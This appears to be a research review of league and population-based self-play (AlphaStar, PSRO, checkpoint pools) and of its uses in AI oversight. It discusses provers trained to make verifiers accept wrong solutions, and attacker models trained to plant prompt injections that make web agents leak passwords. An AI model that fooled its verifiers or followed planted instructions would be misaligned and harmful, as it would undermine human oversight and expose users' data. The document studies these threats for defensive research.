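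Prioritization does not by itself stop strategic cycling. Suppose the pool contains rock, paper and scissors, and the learner plays a single move rather than a mix. Opponents are weighted by (1 − x)², where x is the learner's win rate against them, counting a draw as half a win. While the learner plays rock, it faces paper in 80 per cent of games and rock in 20 per cent, so its best response is scissors. Once it plays scissors, most of the weight moves to rock, so it switches to paper, and then back to rock. In fictitious play, the players' average strategies approach equilibrium in this game, but the proof doesn't cover weights that depend on the learner's latest results.

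### What DeepMind's tests measured

Vinyals and colleagues tested the league by ablation, which means training again with parts of the system removed. They first compared four ways of choosing opponents, all without exploiters. The last column is their measure of forgetting.

| Training opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Past versions, uniform | 1,143 | 69% |
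| Past versions, prioritized | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current, half prioritized past | 1,540 | 71% |

On the Elo scale in this paper, an agent d points ahead should win 1/(1 + e^(−d/400)) of its games. The plain self-play agent should therefore beat the agent trained on a uniform pool about 72 per cent of the time, although it forgot much more. Mixing past versions into self-play almost removed this trade-off. The mixed agent was about as strong as the plain self-play agent, and its worst result against its own past versions was 25 percentage points better.

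Prioritization had almost no effect on forgetting when the agents trained only on past versions, but it raised their rating by 130 points. Vinyals and colleagues also report that it made the population less exploitable. They did not test an even mixture of current play and uniformly chosen past versions, so their results don't show whether prioritization still helps when half the games are against the current version. OpenAI Five's simpler approach of reserving a fixed share of games for current play may provide much of the benefit.

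The second comparison added exploiters to the agent that divided its games between current and past versions.

| League | Main agent's Elo rating | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

The total gain of 284 points means winning about 67 per cent of games against the agent trained without exploiters. Relative population performance measures how a whole league does against another when each plays its equilibrium mixture. The exploiters count as members, so part of the increase in this measure may come simply from having more kinds of player to mix. Relative population performance doesn't measure how exploitable the main agent is alone, and Vinyals and colleagues did not report the forgetting measure for this comparison.

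Several other things limit what the second comparison can show:

- Adding exploiters also added learning agents. The comparison has no league that used the same extra computation on more main agents, so some of the gain could come from scale.
- The agents used to calculate the ratings included at least 20 league exploiters from the full AlphaStar run. Training with exploiters may have prepared the main agent for this particular test.
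- League exploiters were only added on top of main exploiters, so their separate effect is unknown.
- The experiments used one map and one race, and stopped after 10 billion steps. At the reported training speed, each agent in the full run processed about 190 billion.

Each rating came from 11,000 games, so the ratings are precise for these particular agents, but the games don't show how much the ratings would change if DeepMind repeated the training.

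The exploiters also depended on human play. Without any human data, the main agent's rating was 149. It rose to 1,020 when training started from the human-imitating network, and to 1,540 when the agent was also penalized for straying from human play and rewarded for following human build orders, which specify what a player constructs and when. These gains are much larger than the gain from exploiters. Much of the league's variety probably came from people, and the exploiters then looked for weaknesses in strategies that people had already found.

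The full run produced little cycling among the main agents. Vinyals and colleagues counted sets of three players of Protoss, one of the game's three races, in which each beat the next at least 70 per cent of the time, as in rock-paper-scissors. About 3,000,000 of these cycles included an exploiter, and only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents. The larger number of possible sets with an exploiter can't explain the whole difference. If a quarter of the players were main agents, about one set in 64 would contain only main agents, but only about one in 15,000 of the cycles did.

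Newer main agents consistently beat older ones, so one network could apparently handle most of the strategies the league had found. For these agents, forgetting old skills may have been a bigger problem than strategic cycling. A main agent could still have a weakness that no member of the league had learned to exploit.

### When exploiters stop winning

The main exploiters became less successful as AlphaStar's training went on. Over the same period, the main agents did better against 17 held-out agents, each trained to follow a chosen human strategy. Vinyals and colleagues took both trends as signs that the main agents were becoming more robust.

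In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) rebuilt AlphaStar's league and found that its exploiters gradually lost the ability to find weaknesses, perhaps because an exploiter that explores freely has too many strategies to search once its opponent is strong. They also cite recorded games in which AlphaStar lost easily to Grandmaster players who used uncommon strategies, such as the "cannon rush", in which a player builds gun turrets near the opponent's base early in the game.

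AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level, above 99.8 per cent of ranked players. But it played under anonymous accounts, so opponents couldn't knowingly study it and prepare a strategy against it. Vinyals and colleagues note that their evaluation didn't directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar would be in repeated play.

ROA-Star, a program by Huang and colleagues, narrows the exploiters' search by assigning each one a human build order until its next reset. Some exploiters start from the latest main agent and refine a build order that already works well for it. Others start from the human-imitating network and learn a build order that the main agent carries out badly. In five-day experiments, giving exploiters random build orders improved the main agent's worst result, and choosing them deliberately improved it further.

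After ten days of training with equal computing resources, ROA-Star's main agent won at least 44 per cent of its games against every member of both leagues, while the rebuilt AlphaStar's lowest win rate was 1 per cent. Their average win rates were much closer, at 84 and 70 per cent, so an average can hide a serious weakness. ROA-Star also trained its agents to predict what their opponents were building, so better exploiters account for only part of the difference. Huang and colleagues compared ROA-Star with their own briefly trained reconstruction of AlphaStar, not with DeepMind's finished agent.

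Huang and colleagues then asked three professional players to play 20 games each against ROA-Star, which had trained for 50 days, and encouraged them to look for weaknesses. ROA-Star won 32 of the 60 games. It led all three players early on but finished level with two of them, so those two must have won more than half of their later games. The researchers conclude that the players found no strategy that consistently beat ROA-Star, but the players did improve against it within 20 games.

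A more direct test is to freeze the finished agent and train a new opponent against it until the opponent stops improving. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports this test for Street Fighter, a two-player fighting game. Agents trained in a league or with PSRO were harder to exploit than agents from single-agent training, but a new opponent still learned to beat each of them. Its success rate against the league's agent was about 94 per cent, which means that agent was still far from equilibrium.

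A falling exploiter win rate within the league is weak evidence that the main agent has improved, because the rate also falls if the exploiters get worse at searching for weaknesses. A separate attacker with a different starting point or a larger training budget can help distinguish the two explanations.

### Smaller leagues

Few research groups could copy AlphaStar's league at full size. *TStarBot-X* (2020), another StarCraft II program, kept all three kinds of agent but used only one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. It generated training data at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed. According to Huang and colleagues, its developers later added more variety by resetting exploiters to several different networks trained on human games and using hand-written rules to guide the main agent's exploration.

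*An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023) describes a simpler league for simulated football. A main agent trains continuously against prioritized opponents, while an exploiter restarts each generation and plays only the newest main agent. The exploiter still searches for the main agent's current weaknesses, but no agent searches for strategies that beat the whole league.

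Many recent systems have no exploiters. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* trains three simulated drones to catch a fourth. Each side plays half its games against the newest opponent and half against past opponents, weighted by (1 − x)². The score x also depends on how long the chase lasts, because an evader that survives nine seconds is a better opponent than one caught in two. The table gives the share of 10,000 episodes in which the pursuers made a catch.

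| Pursuers' training | Scripted evader | Evader from plain self-play | Evader from prioritized training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 69.3% | 50.9% | 22.5% |
| Half newest, half prioritized past | 88.1% | 93.3% | 88.4% |

The advantage was large against all three evaders, including the scripted one, so the pursuers had improved in general as well as at countering old opponents. The experiment didn't include a uniform pool, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from prioritization and how much from using past opponents at all.

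Another option is to add policies from other kinds of training. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained racing drones against opponents drawn from their own checkpoints with probability 75 per cent, and otherwise from a fixed set of 20 policies. Four had learned to fly as fast as possible without seeing other drones, and 16 came from groups of agents that had trained together. These policies flew in ways that the learner's past selves didn't, though none was trained to exploit the learner.

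Geles and colleagues compared this league with training on past checkpoints alone. In 64,000 simulated four-drone races, agents trained only on checkpoints completed about 80 per cent of the course on average, with an average lap time of 5.06 seconds. The league agents completed more of the course, with an average lap time of 4.96 seconds. Some policies in the races came from the same kinds of training as the league's fixed set, which favoured the league agents.

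A second test avoids that problem by racing each policy only against copies of itself. Both methods completed about 90 per cent of the course with four drones, the number used in training, but the league agents outperformed the others as the number rose towards eight. This supports adding outside policies when agents face unfamiliar conditions. It is weaker evidence about exploitability, because racing is not zero-sum and both drones lose when they collide.

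*AlphaExploitem* (2026) also uses outside policies to train a poker agent. The agent plays against a league made up of the highest-rated checkpoints, a buffer of other past versions and a set of hand-written weak players. The weak players are meant to teach the agent to take advantage of common mistakes, so their purpose is almost the opposite of that of an exploiter, which takes advantage of the main agent's mistakes.

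Starting with more varied teachers does not always produce a stronger agent. In *Alpha-Kitten* (2026), agents for the card game Exploding Kittens first learned to imitate several teachers and then improved through league self-play. After this training, agents that had imitated six versions of one algorithm beat agents that had imitated six different teachers. The winner also depended on the scoring rule, since one agent won the most games in total and another beat the most opponents. A league that rewards average results can therefore select an agent that wins heavily against weak players, even if the goal is an agent with no bad match-ups.

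### An exploiter for a verifier

In oversight training, the closest equivalent to a main exploiter would be a prover trained only to convince the current verifier that wrong solutions are correct. The sneaky role in Kirchner and colleagues' prover-verifier game is already rewarded for this. A league would train a separate model for the role, freeze it once it succeeded often enough, add it to the verifier's pool, and start the next one from the original language model.

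The reset could matter a great deal. Suppose a verifier looks only for error A, and its prover has hidden A for so long that only one solution in 1,000 contains error B. A batch of 100 solutions then has less than a 10 per cent chance of including B. If the original model makes error B in one of every 20 wrong solutions, the first batch from an exploiter reset to that model will almost certainly include some. The verifier misses B 80 per cent of the time and A only 10 per cent, so the reward quickly moves the exploiter towards B.

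Resetting doesn't help if the original model almost never makes the error. Researchers could then borrow Huang and colleagues' approach and assign each exploiter a type of error, such as a missing case or a misused theorem, starting with types that are rare in the pool. They would need to check that the exploiter makes that type of error. ROA-Star had a similar problem, because an exploiter could earn reward by building the common units in its assigned plan and leaving out the essential ones.

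A league exploiter would be a prover trained to fool all the saved verifiers. It would look for errors that every version misses, perhaps because they all started from the same language model. This would be especially useful if the deployed system chose one of several verifiers at random, since an error they all miss would get through regardless of the choice.

Exploiters are easier to use in StarCraft than in oversight, partly because the game's rules determine who won. In oversight, a prover can earn reward for fooling a verifier only if something other than the verifier establishes that the prover's solution is wrong, so exploiters have to train on problems with known answers. They may miss weaknesses that appear only on problems too hard for anyone to check.

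A verifier also differs from a StarCraft agent in that it can beat every exploiter by rejecting every solution, which would make it useless. Its training therefore needs to include correct solutions too, and researchers have to track how many of them it accepts.

Exploiters also can't raise the limit set by the game. If the verifier can look for only one error at a time, a new exploiter can always hide the other and pass AlphaStar's 70 per cent threshold, however many exploiters the pool already contains. So if new exploiters keep succeeding, the verifier may be cycling strategically, or it may still have undiscovered weaknesses. Training a fresh verifier on all the exploiters' solutions would help distinguish between these explanations.

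## What do the remedies cost, and do they beat plain self-play at equal compute?

Plain self-play keeps only the newest version of each player, and every training game is against the strongest opponent available. Every remedy adds work, whether it is playing old opponents, storing them, training new ones or measuring how the opponents perform against one another. A fair test therefore gives plain self-play the same amount of compute.

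Few experiments compare the remedies with plain self-play at equal compute. In the largest, ordinary self-play with a bonus for unpredictable play matched or beat neural fictitious self-play and PSRO in five games, but training against a pool of past checkpoints was not tested. A smaller experiment did test it, and the pool-trained agents won more games than the others but were not clearly harder to exploit.

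### Where the extra computation goes

The best-known systems used a lot of compute. Vinyals and colleagues trained each of AlphaStar's 12 learning agents on 32 of Google's TPU chips for 44 days, or nearly 17,000 chip-days in total. Only three of the 12 were main agents, so three quarters of that hardware trained exploiters. OpenAI Five trained for ten months and used about 770 petaflop/s-days to optimise its network, or roughly 7 × 10²² operations. These 2019 figures don't isolate the compute added by past opponents, because neither company repeated the full run without them.

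The simplest cost is games against outdated opponents. In a uniform pool of k checkpoints, the newest gets a share of 1/k. Suppose a checkpoint joins the pool every 10,000 games. By the time the learner has played a million games, the number against whichever opponent was newest at the time is

10,000 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100) ≈ 52,000,

or about 5 per cent. The rest are not all wasted, since the second-newest checkpoint is usually almost as strong, but many are against opponents that the learner already beats every time. Reserving 80 per cent of games for the newest opponent is much cheaper. The learner then needs only 25 per cent more games to meet that opponent as often as it would in plain self-play.

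When one network plays both sides, frozen opponents also reduce the amount of training data, because a game against a checkpoint provides experience from only one seat instead of two. If 80 per cent of games are against the current copy and 20 per cent are against checkpoints, the same number of games yields 10 per cent less experience than plain self-play.

Checkpoints are easy to store but may be hard to run. A hundred copies of a model with 7 billion weights take up 1.4 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. But a model has to be in an accelerator's memory to play, and an accelerator with 80 gigabytes can hold at most five of these models. A program must therefore draw from a few loaded opponents at a time or spend time swapping them. A verifier that trains on stored solutions doesn't need to load the old models.

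PSRO takes much more compute because every iteration trains a new policy for each player. A typical run on Leduc Hold'em, a poker game with a six-card deck, uses 10,000 games per player in each of 100 iterations, or 2 million games in total.

PSRO also has to fill in its payoff table. If researchers keep 20 debaters for each side and run 100 debates per pairing, the table has 400 entries and takes 40,000 debates to fill. Adding one more debater to each side adds 21² − 20² = 41 pairings, or 4,100 debates.

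| Policies per side | Debates for the whole table | Debates to add one policy per side |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,500 | 1,100 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 2,100 |
| 20 | 40,000 | 4,100 |
| 50 | 250,000 | 10,100 |

A hundred debates give only a rough estimate of the win rate. For evenly matched debaters, the standard error is 5 percentage points, and halving it takes four times as many debates. If the judge votes eight times per debate, as in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the 40,000 debates also require 320,000 votes.

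Filling in the table of results can take more games than training the policies. If each new debater trains on 10,000 debates, a new pair takes 20,000. At 100 debates per pairing, adding the pair to the table takes more than that once the pool reaches 100 policies per side. At 3,000 per pairing, the number used in the Self-Play PSRO experiments, this happens at three policies per side. A game that treats both players alike needs only about half the table, because the result of policy v against policy w also gives the result of w against v. A generator and a critic have different jobs, so they need the full table.

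### Cheaper best responses

*Pipeline PSRO* (McAleer, Fox and colleagues, 2020) trains several policies at once, arranged in levels, instead of finishing each before starting the next. The lowest trains against the equilibrium mixture of all the finished policies, and each of the others trains against a mixture that also includes the unfinished policies below it. When the lowest stops improving, the program freezes it, and the next one up, already partly trained, becomes the lowest. That policy then faces a fixed mixture until it stops improving too, so the method keeps PSRO's convergence guarantee.

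The pipeline's speed-up should be less than proportional to the number of workers, because the higher policies train against opponents that are still changing. On Leduc Hold'em with three workers, exploitability fell to 0.4 almost twice as fast as when all three trained separate responses to the same mixture. That arrangement was only slightly better than ordinary PSRO, so the pipeline roughly doubled the speed with three times the hardware, saving time but not computation.

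The method also won 71 per cent of its games against four programs for Barrage Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, after 820,000 training games. But those programs could not beat even intermediate human players. McAleer and colleagues did not test plain self-play on either game. They did compare the two approaches in random games with 60 options, where the method reached equilibrium much faster.

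PSRO usually trains each policy from scratch, so each one has to relearn the basics of the game against increasingly strong opponents. Liu, Marris and colleagues (2022), in *NeuPL*, put the whole pool into one network. The network receives the player's observations together with a mixture of opponents, σ, and plays the policy

π(action | observations, σ).

Each σ produces a different policy, but all the policies share what the network has learned about the game. The pool needs only as much storage as a single network, and that network can also learn to estimate the payoff table without separate evaluation games. However, the old policies are no longer frozen, so an update meant for a new policy can also change them.

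Liu and colleagues tested the method on a game in which players collect rock, paper and scissors items while seeing only a small area in front of them. Their population of eight policies beat populations of eight from PSRO, even when PSRO had made twice as many updates. They also trained new opponents against fixed mixtures of the finished policies. Opponents trained from scratch never learned to beat a mixture of four or seven policies, but opponents that started with the trained network's perception and memory did. A policy that resists an attacker trained from scratch may therefore still be easy to exploit for one already trained on the game.

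*Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek, 2026) describes another way to play fewer games. PSRO normally plays one set of games to train the first player's response and another to train the second's. The paper's method plays one set, with both players using their current mixtures, and computes both responses from those games. This cuts the 2 million Leduc games to 1 million, and the saving grows with the number of players.

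The record contains little about moves that the current mixtures rarely make, and a best response may depend on those moves. This hardly mattered in a tiny poker game where the record covered everything, but in Leduc Hold'em exploitability levelled off higher than under PSRO. Making 10 per cent of moves at random helped somewhat. Taking half the moves from the responses still in training worked better, bringing exploitability close to PSRO's with half as many games. Running the ordinary procedure in every tenth iteration closed the remaining gap, bringing the total to 1.1 million games.

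The theory behind this is weaker than the results. Under the paper's theorem, if a share δ of the moves is exploratory and each response is within ε of the best, the final strategies form an equilibrium to within ε + 2Rδ, where R is the gap between the highest and lowest possible payoffs. At δ = 0.5 the bound is ε + R, which any pair of strategies satisfies. Bighashdel and colleagues also acknowledge that PSRO, even with their savings, needs many more games than most multi-agent training methods.

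### How many policies a pool needs

The compute a pool needs also depends on how many policies it has to hold. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose that many games people play share a shape. Its height represents skill, and its width represents how many strategies of similar skill beat one another in cycles. The shape is narrow at the bottom, widest in the middle and narrow again at the top, where few strategies do well against all others.

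One way to find the layers is to solve the game, set aside the strategies that its equilibrium uses, solve what is left, and repeat. The first group set aside is the top layer. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that if a pool contains a whole layer, any new strategy that beats every member of the pool must come from a higher layer. When the procedure reached the pool's complete layer, none of the remaining strategies could beat that layer's equilibrium mixture. A strategy that beats every member of the layer also beats the mixture, so the procedure must have set it aside earlier, as part of a higher layer.

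A four-move game from *Pipeline PSRO* illustrates this. Rock, paper and scissors beat one another for a stake of 1, and a fourth move beats all three for a stake of 2/5. The fourth move is the top layer and the other three are the layer below. The best response to rock alone is paper, because it wins 1 and the fourth move wins only 2/5. Players that answer only the newest move therefore cycle through rock, paper and scissors forever and never find the fourth move. Against an equal mixture of those three, each of them averages 0 and the fourth move wins 2/5, so training finds it. McAleer and colleagues used this game to show that Balduzzi and colleagues' rectified Nash method can stop before finding the fourth move.

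In this example, the pool both stops the cycling and lets the players improve. Holding a whole layer is enough but not always necessary. A real learner maximises its average score against the pool instead of trying to beat every member.

Czarnecki and colleagues found evidence for the shape by sampling strategies in nine games and sorting them into layers. They also found that population size affected whether training converged. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found a similar pattern in human games from two online chess sites, with the most cycling among players rated 1300 to 1700, and *JiangJun* (2023) found one in online human games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess. If this holds generally, a pool needs to be largest at intermediate skill, and starting from a model that already plays well avoids the widest layers.

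Researchers can't use the theorem to choose a pool size, because finding the layers requires the result of every strategy against every other, which is impossible to get in a large game. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains cycles of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, far more than any pool could hold. NeurIPS (2020) accepted their paper, but its meta-review called the paper borderline and said it was hard to predict whether the ideas would lead to anything practical.

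One practical approach is to add policies to the pool until new ones no longer receive weight in the equilibrium mixture. In Liu and colleagues' item-collecting game, the number of distinct policies levelled off at 12 regardless of how many the network could hold, and allowing more than eight made little difference. They suspect that training struggled to find a policy that could beat the first 12, which would mean the number depends on the learner as well as the game. In simulated two-a-side football, most of the weight went to each policy's immediate predecessor, so the procedure was close to plain self-play.

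### Seven thousand runs

*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) has the most thorough comparison with plain self-play. Policy-gradient methods are a form of reinforcement learning that directly raises the probability of actions that led to more reward. Most researchers believed that these methods fail in self-play when players have hidden information, but Rudolph and colleagues suspected that nobody had tuned them properly.

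They used five games. One is Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice per player. The other four are two versions each of noughts and crosses and Hex, a game of connecting opposite edges of the board. These four use nine-cell boards, and players can't see each other's pieces. A player who picks an occupied cell chooses again in the "classical" version and loses the turn in the "abrupt" one. An information state is a distinct situation a player can face, given what that player knows. Each of the five games has between 6 million and 27 million information states, compared with 936 in Leduc Hold'em, the usual test.

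The games are still small enough to compute exploitability exactly, without relying on trained attackers. Rudolph and colleagues wrote a program that finds the best response to a policy in about 30 to 90 seconds, using a representation roughly 1,000 times more compact than the full game tree. They average what a best-responding opponent can win as each of the two players, so a score of 0 means the policy is an equilibrium and 1 means the opponent wins every game.

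The study compared seven algorithms. Three were policy-gradient methods in plain self-play, including PPO, a widely used method that limits how far each update can change the policy. The others were neural fictitious self-play, PSRO, ESCHER (from a family of methods developed for poker) and R-NaD (which DeepMind used for Stratego). Each algorithm was run with 50 randomly chosen settings per game, three times per setting, for 10 million steps per run. The five best settings were then run ten more times each.

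5 games × 7 algorithms × (50 × 3 + 5 × 10) = 7,000 runs

Rudolph and colleagues' experiment took more than 345,000 hours of processor time. They expected the game-theoretic methods to lose, so they gave every algorithm the same number of settings and published all the results.

The three policy-gradient methods did best and were about equal. Neural fictitious self-play and R-NaD sometimes matched or nearly matched them but usually did worse, and ESCHER was never competitive. PSRO sometimes found an equilibrium in classical Dark Hex, where the first player has a deterministic strategy that always wins, but it did badly in most of the other games. Direct matches between the algorithms gave a similar ranking.

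The table shows PSRO's exploitability in four of the games. The best tenth of the settings matched or beat the figures in the second and fourth columns.

| Game | Best tenth of settings | Median setting | Best tenth, longer training per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Hex | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

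One of the self-play methods scored about 0.14 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 0.20 in Abrupt Dark Hex. These figures come from trained attackers and may be too low, but they are far below PSRO's median of 1. PSRO's result resembles double oracle's lack of early progress in rock-paper-scissors. Training each response for longer made the results worse, probably because the total stayed at 10 million steps, which left time for fewer responses.

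Rudolph and colleagues also ran fictitious play with exact best responses and no networks. After 512 rounds, its exploitability was still between 0.10 and 0.29 in three of the four board games, so poor network training does not fully explain the high exploitability. A method from the same family of poker methods as ESCHER had reached 0.001 or less. But ESCHER was the weakest of the neural methods, so an approach that does well with exact calculations may not do well with networks.

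The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of training against past opponents, because the methods also differed in how they learned. Its versions of neural fictitious self-play and PSRO learn the value of each action and usually pick the action with the highest value, while the self-play methods adjust action probabilities directly. None of the seven methods combined PPO with a pool of checkpoints, which is closer to what OpenAI Five did.

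### Randomness as another explanation

If plain self-play can work without past opponents, something else must be stopping the cycles. The likeliest candidate is entropy regularization, which rewards a policy for being unpredictable. Entropy is zero when a policy always makes the same choice and highest when all choices are equally likely. Magnetic mirror descent, one of the three self-play methods, chooses the new policy π that maximises

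expected reward − α · KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) · KL(π, π_old).

KL measures how different two policies are. The middle term pulls the policy towards a fixed policy ρ with strength α. If ρ makes every choice equally often, this has the same effect as an entropy bonus. The last term keeps each update small.

The verifier that can look for only one of two errors shows how this stops a cycle. Let x be the logarithm of the odds that the verifier looks for A, and y the logarithm of the odds that the prover hides A, so that both are zero at the even split. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.2, an update close to equilibrium is approximately

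x_new = (x + 0.07y) / 1.02

y_new = (y − 0.07x) / 1.02.

Without the pull, the divisor would be 1 and each update would take the pair about 0.2 per cent further from equilibrium, so the models would spiral outwards. With the pull, each update brings them about 1.7 per cent closer, and the distance halves every 40 updates. The newest verifier itself approaches the even split, whereas in fictitious play only the average of all past verifiers does.

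Entropy regularization may also prevent forgetting. A prover that faces the broad verifier does equally well with either error, so even a small entropy bonus makes it use both, and the verifier keeps practising on both. But when the true equilibrium is uneven, the bonus pulls both players away from it, so many researchers reduce α during training.

Rudolph and colleagues found that exploitability depended heavily on the size of the bonus. The best values were between 0.05 and 0.2, while the defaults in seven popular software libraries range from 0 to 0.01. Some failures that earlier papers blamed on self-play may therefore have come from too little randomness.

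### A pool and plain self-play with the same learner

In *FootsiesGym*, McDonald, Tsang and Kerr (2026) come closer to isolating the effect of a pool. They used a simple two-player fighting game in which attacks, blocks and movement counter one another much as in rock-paper-scissors. They trained PPO with an entropy bonus that shrinks from 0.1 to zero, first without a pool and then with a pool of up to 16 checkpoints, keeping the network, settings and 25 million steps the same. With the pool, 80 per cent of games were still against the current policy, and the rest favoured checkpoints that the learner was losing to.

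The experiments also included PPO with a constant entropy bonus and EMAgnet, which pulls the policy towards a running average of its own past weights. Each method had five training runs. The agents trained with a pool on average beat agents from each of the other three methods, with 2,400 games per comparison.

McDonald and colleagues then froze each final agent and trained three new opponents to beat it. None of the agents won often against these opponents. Those trained with a pool drew relatively often, but their results were not statistically significantly different from those of either version of plain self-play. EMAgnet beat both versions of plain self-play in direct matches, yet the new opponents did best against it, so winning more games is not evidence of being harder to exploit.

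The experiment can't rule out an effect of the pool on exploitability. Five runs per method can miss a moderate effect, the trained opponents may have missed weaknesses, and the researchers tuned all the methods only lightly. The pool also needed separate evaluation games to estimate win rates, so equal training steps did not mean exactly equal computation.

The game also shows a weakness of entropy regularization. Its strongest move requires the player to hold the attack button for 15 consecutive decisions and then release it while moving. Three of the six actions include an attack and two of them release it in the right way, so a random player completes the sequence with probability

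(1/2)¹⁵ × 1/3 ≈ 0.00001.

The agents almost never used the move. One version of PPO learned it briefly and then lost it. The bonus for randomness makes the move harder to complete even for a player that knows it. The player must hold a button for 15 decisions in a row, and if it lets go 5 per cent of the time at each decision, it succeeds in only 46 per cent of attempts. Such a bonus can keep simple alternatives in use but may drive out strategies that need a long series of correct choices. The pool of past versions did not help the agents discover the move either, since none of those versions had used it for long.

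### Larger games and longer training

Ten million steps on a nine-cell board is arguably a poor test of the older methods, which were meant for StarCraft. Rudolph and colleagues' preliminary experiments suggest that all seven algorithms would have kept improving with more training. A short run hurts PSRO most because it has to train complete best responses before it benefits much from mixing them. Rudolph and colleagues also tested only the original version of PSRO, not the later ones designed to produce safer mixtures early in training.

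Results from larger games partly support this reply. Past opponents helped in AlphaStar's ablations and in Bansal and colleagues' wrestling experiments, though neither comparison shows whether a larger entropy bonus would have done as well. Bighashdel and colleagues found that PSRO was less exploitable than two standard methods of simultaneous training in three simulated chasing and pushing games. Those methods produce policies that always act the same way in the same situation, while PSRO can mix several such policies, so it had an advantage wherever unpredictability mattered.

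PSRO also becomes less practical at scale, because each new best response takes more compute to train as the game gets harder. A checkpoint pool avoids this added computation, so it is the more plausible remedy for large models. It may also preserve complicated strategies, since an old checkpoint can still carry one out from beginning to end, whereas random variation in a newer model's choices would almost never reproduce it.

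This matters for language models, where randomness in individual words mostly changes the phrasing. A misleading argument that depends on several carefully prepared steps resembles the 15-decision attack more than a choice between rock and paper.

Language-model training often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, which is the same formula with ρ set to that model instead of to even play. This penalty preserves old errors only as often as the original model made them. Suppose the original model made error B in one of every 20 wrong solutions, and the broad verifier catches each error with probability 0.8. The prover gains nothing from either error, so the penalty returns it to hiding B 5 per cent of the time. A verifier that looks only for A would then catch 86.5 per cent of the errors, compared with the broad verifier's 80 per cent, so training would still replace the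 broad verifier with the narrow one. Old provers that hid B could supply the missing examples of that error.

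## Does a defender trained against past attackers withstand a new one?

Defenders trained against past attackers usually still resist those attackers, but they often do much worse against a new attacker trained against the finished defender. The clearest evidence comes from Go. After nine rounds of attack and defence, one program lost only a few per cent of its games to the earlier attackers, but at a moderate search setting a new attacker beat it 81 per cent of the time.

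The evidence on language models is thinner. In the most direct experiment, training against past opponents raised the share of tasks completed safely by about two percentage points. The tests with new attackers were also less demanding than those in Go.

Most of the language-model work concerns prompt injection, where the defender is an agent and the attacker plants instructions in the material it reads. This is the closest tested case to a prover and a verifier, because one model reads text that another wrote to fool it. The defender also has to finish its task, so it can't ignore everything it reads, just as a verifier can't reject every solution. Researchers therefore measure both the attack success rate and safe completion, the share of tasks the agent finishes without the attack succeeding.

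### Who trains against whom

ARLAS, Wang and colleagues' method, trains the agent against an even mixture of past attackers but trains the attacker only against the newest agent. The agent works on simulated web pages and holds private information, such as a password, that the attacker tries to make it reveal. Both models first imitate successful episodes from larger models, then train against each other for 15 rounds. By the last round, the newest attacker appears in only one in 15 of the agent's episodes.

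The game isn't strictly zero-sum, though Wang and colleagues describe it that way. Both models lose a point if the agent neither leaks the information nor finishes the task. This rule suits the purpose because the attacker gains nothing by merely obstructing the agent.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoER*, give past opponents to both sides. Their attacker can plant several injections during one task and adapt each to what the agent has done so far. In training tasks that include an attack, the pairings are:

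- 40 per cent: current attacker against current defender
- 25 per cent: past attacker against current defender
- 25 per cent: current attacker against past defender
- 10 per cent: fixed attack templates against current defender

Each side's pool holds only four past versions at a time. Every 20 updates, the program checks whether to replace them, giving preference to versions that have earned high rewards.

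*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger system at OpenAI. OpenAI trains an attacker against many defenders at once, including earlier GPT models, with about as much computation as it uses for the reinforcement learning of a production model. It then uses the finished attacker to generate attacks for training later models.

Several other systems use no past opponents. Self-RedTeam trains one network to play both roles, and MAGIC trains separate attacker and defender models in turn. *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) pairs the current attacker with the current defender but gives more weight to tasks on which the defender's results vary. AlphaStar's x(1 − x) rule similarly favoured evenly matched opponents.

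Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue against sharing one network, because a model that can write harmful attacks is unsafe as a defender. Their method, AdvGame, trains two networks at the same time. A running average of each network's weights generates the training data:

new average = (1 − γ) · old average + γ · current weights,

where γ lies between 0 and 1. The average changes more smoothly than the network itself, but it is a poor substitute for a pool because old versions fade quickly. With γ = 0.01, all the versions from more than 500 updates ago together make up less than 1 per cent of it.

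Paulus and colleagues report that their defender resists strong attacks better than earlier defended models, and AgentSafeEvo's attacker and defender both improved during training. Progress therefore doesn't require a pool of past opponents, though neither result shows whether adding one would have helped.

### Signs of forgetting

If language models cycled badly in this kind of training, a later defender would do worse against some early attackers than its predecessors did. Wang and colleagues tested agents from five stages of training against attackers from the same five stages. Later agents generally leaked less information and finished more tasks against any given attacker, while later attackers succeeded more often against any given agent. When agents faced attackers from the same stage, attack success rose over time, so the attacker was improving faster than the agent.

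That agent's good memory is expected, because it had trained against all the past attackers. But Wallace and colleagues saw steady progress in a smaller experiment with one attacker and one defender. The attacker's success rate dipped whenever the defender learned to resist its current approach, then recovered when the attacker found another. Meanwhile, the defender's average resistance on separate tests rose almost continuously. Later versions of the attacker also did better than earlier ones against nearly every version of the defender, so the attacker had forgotten little.

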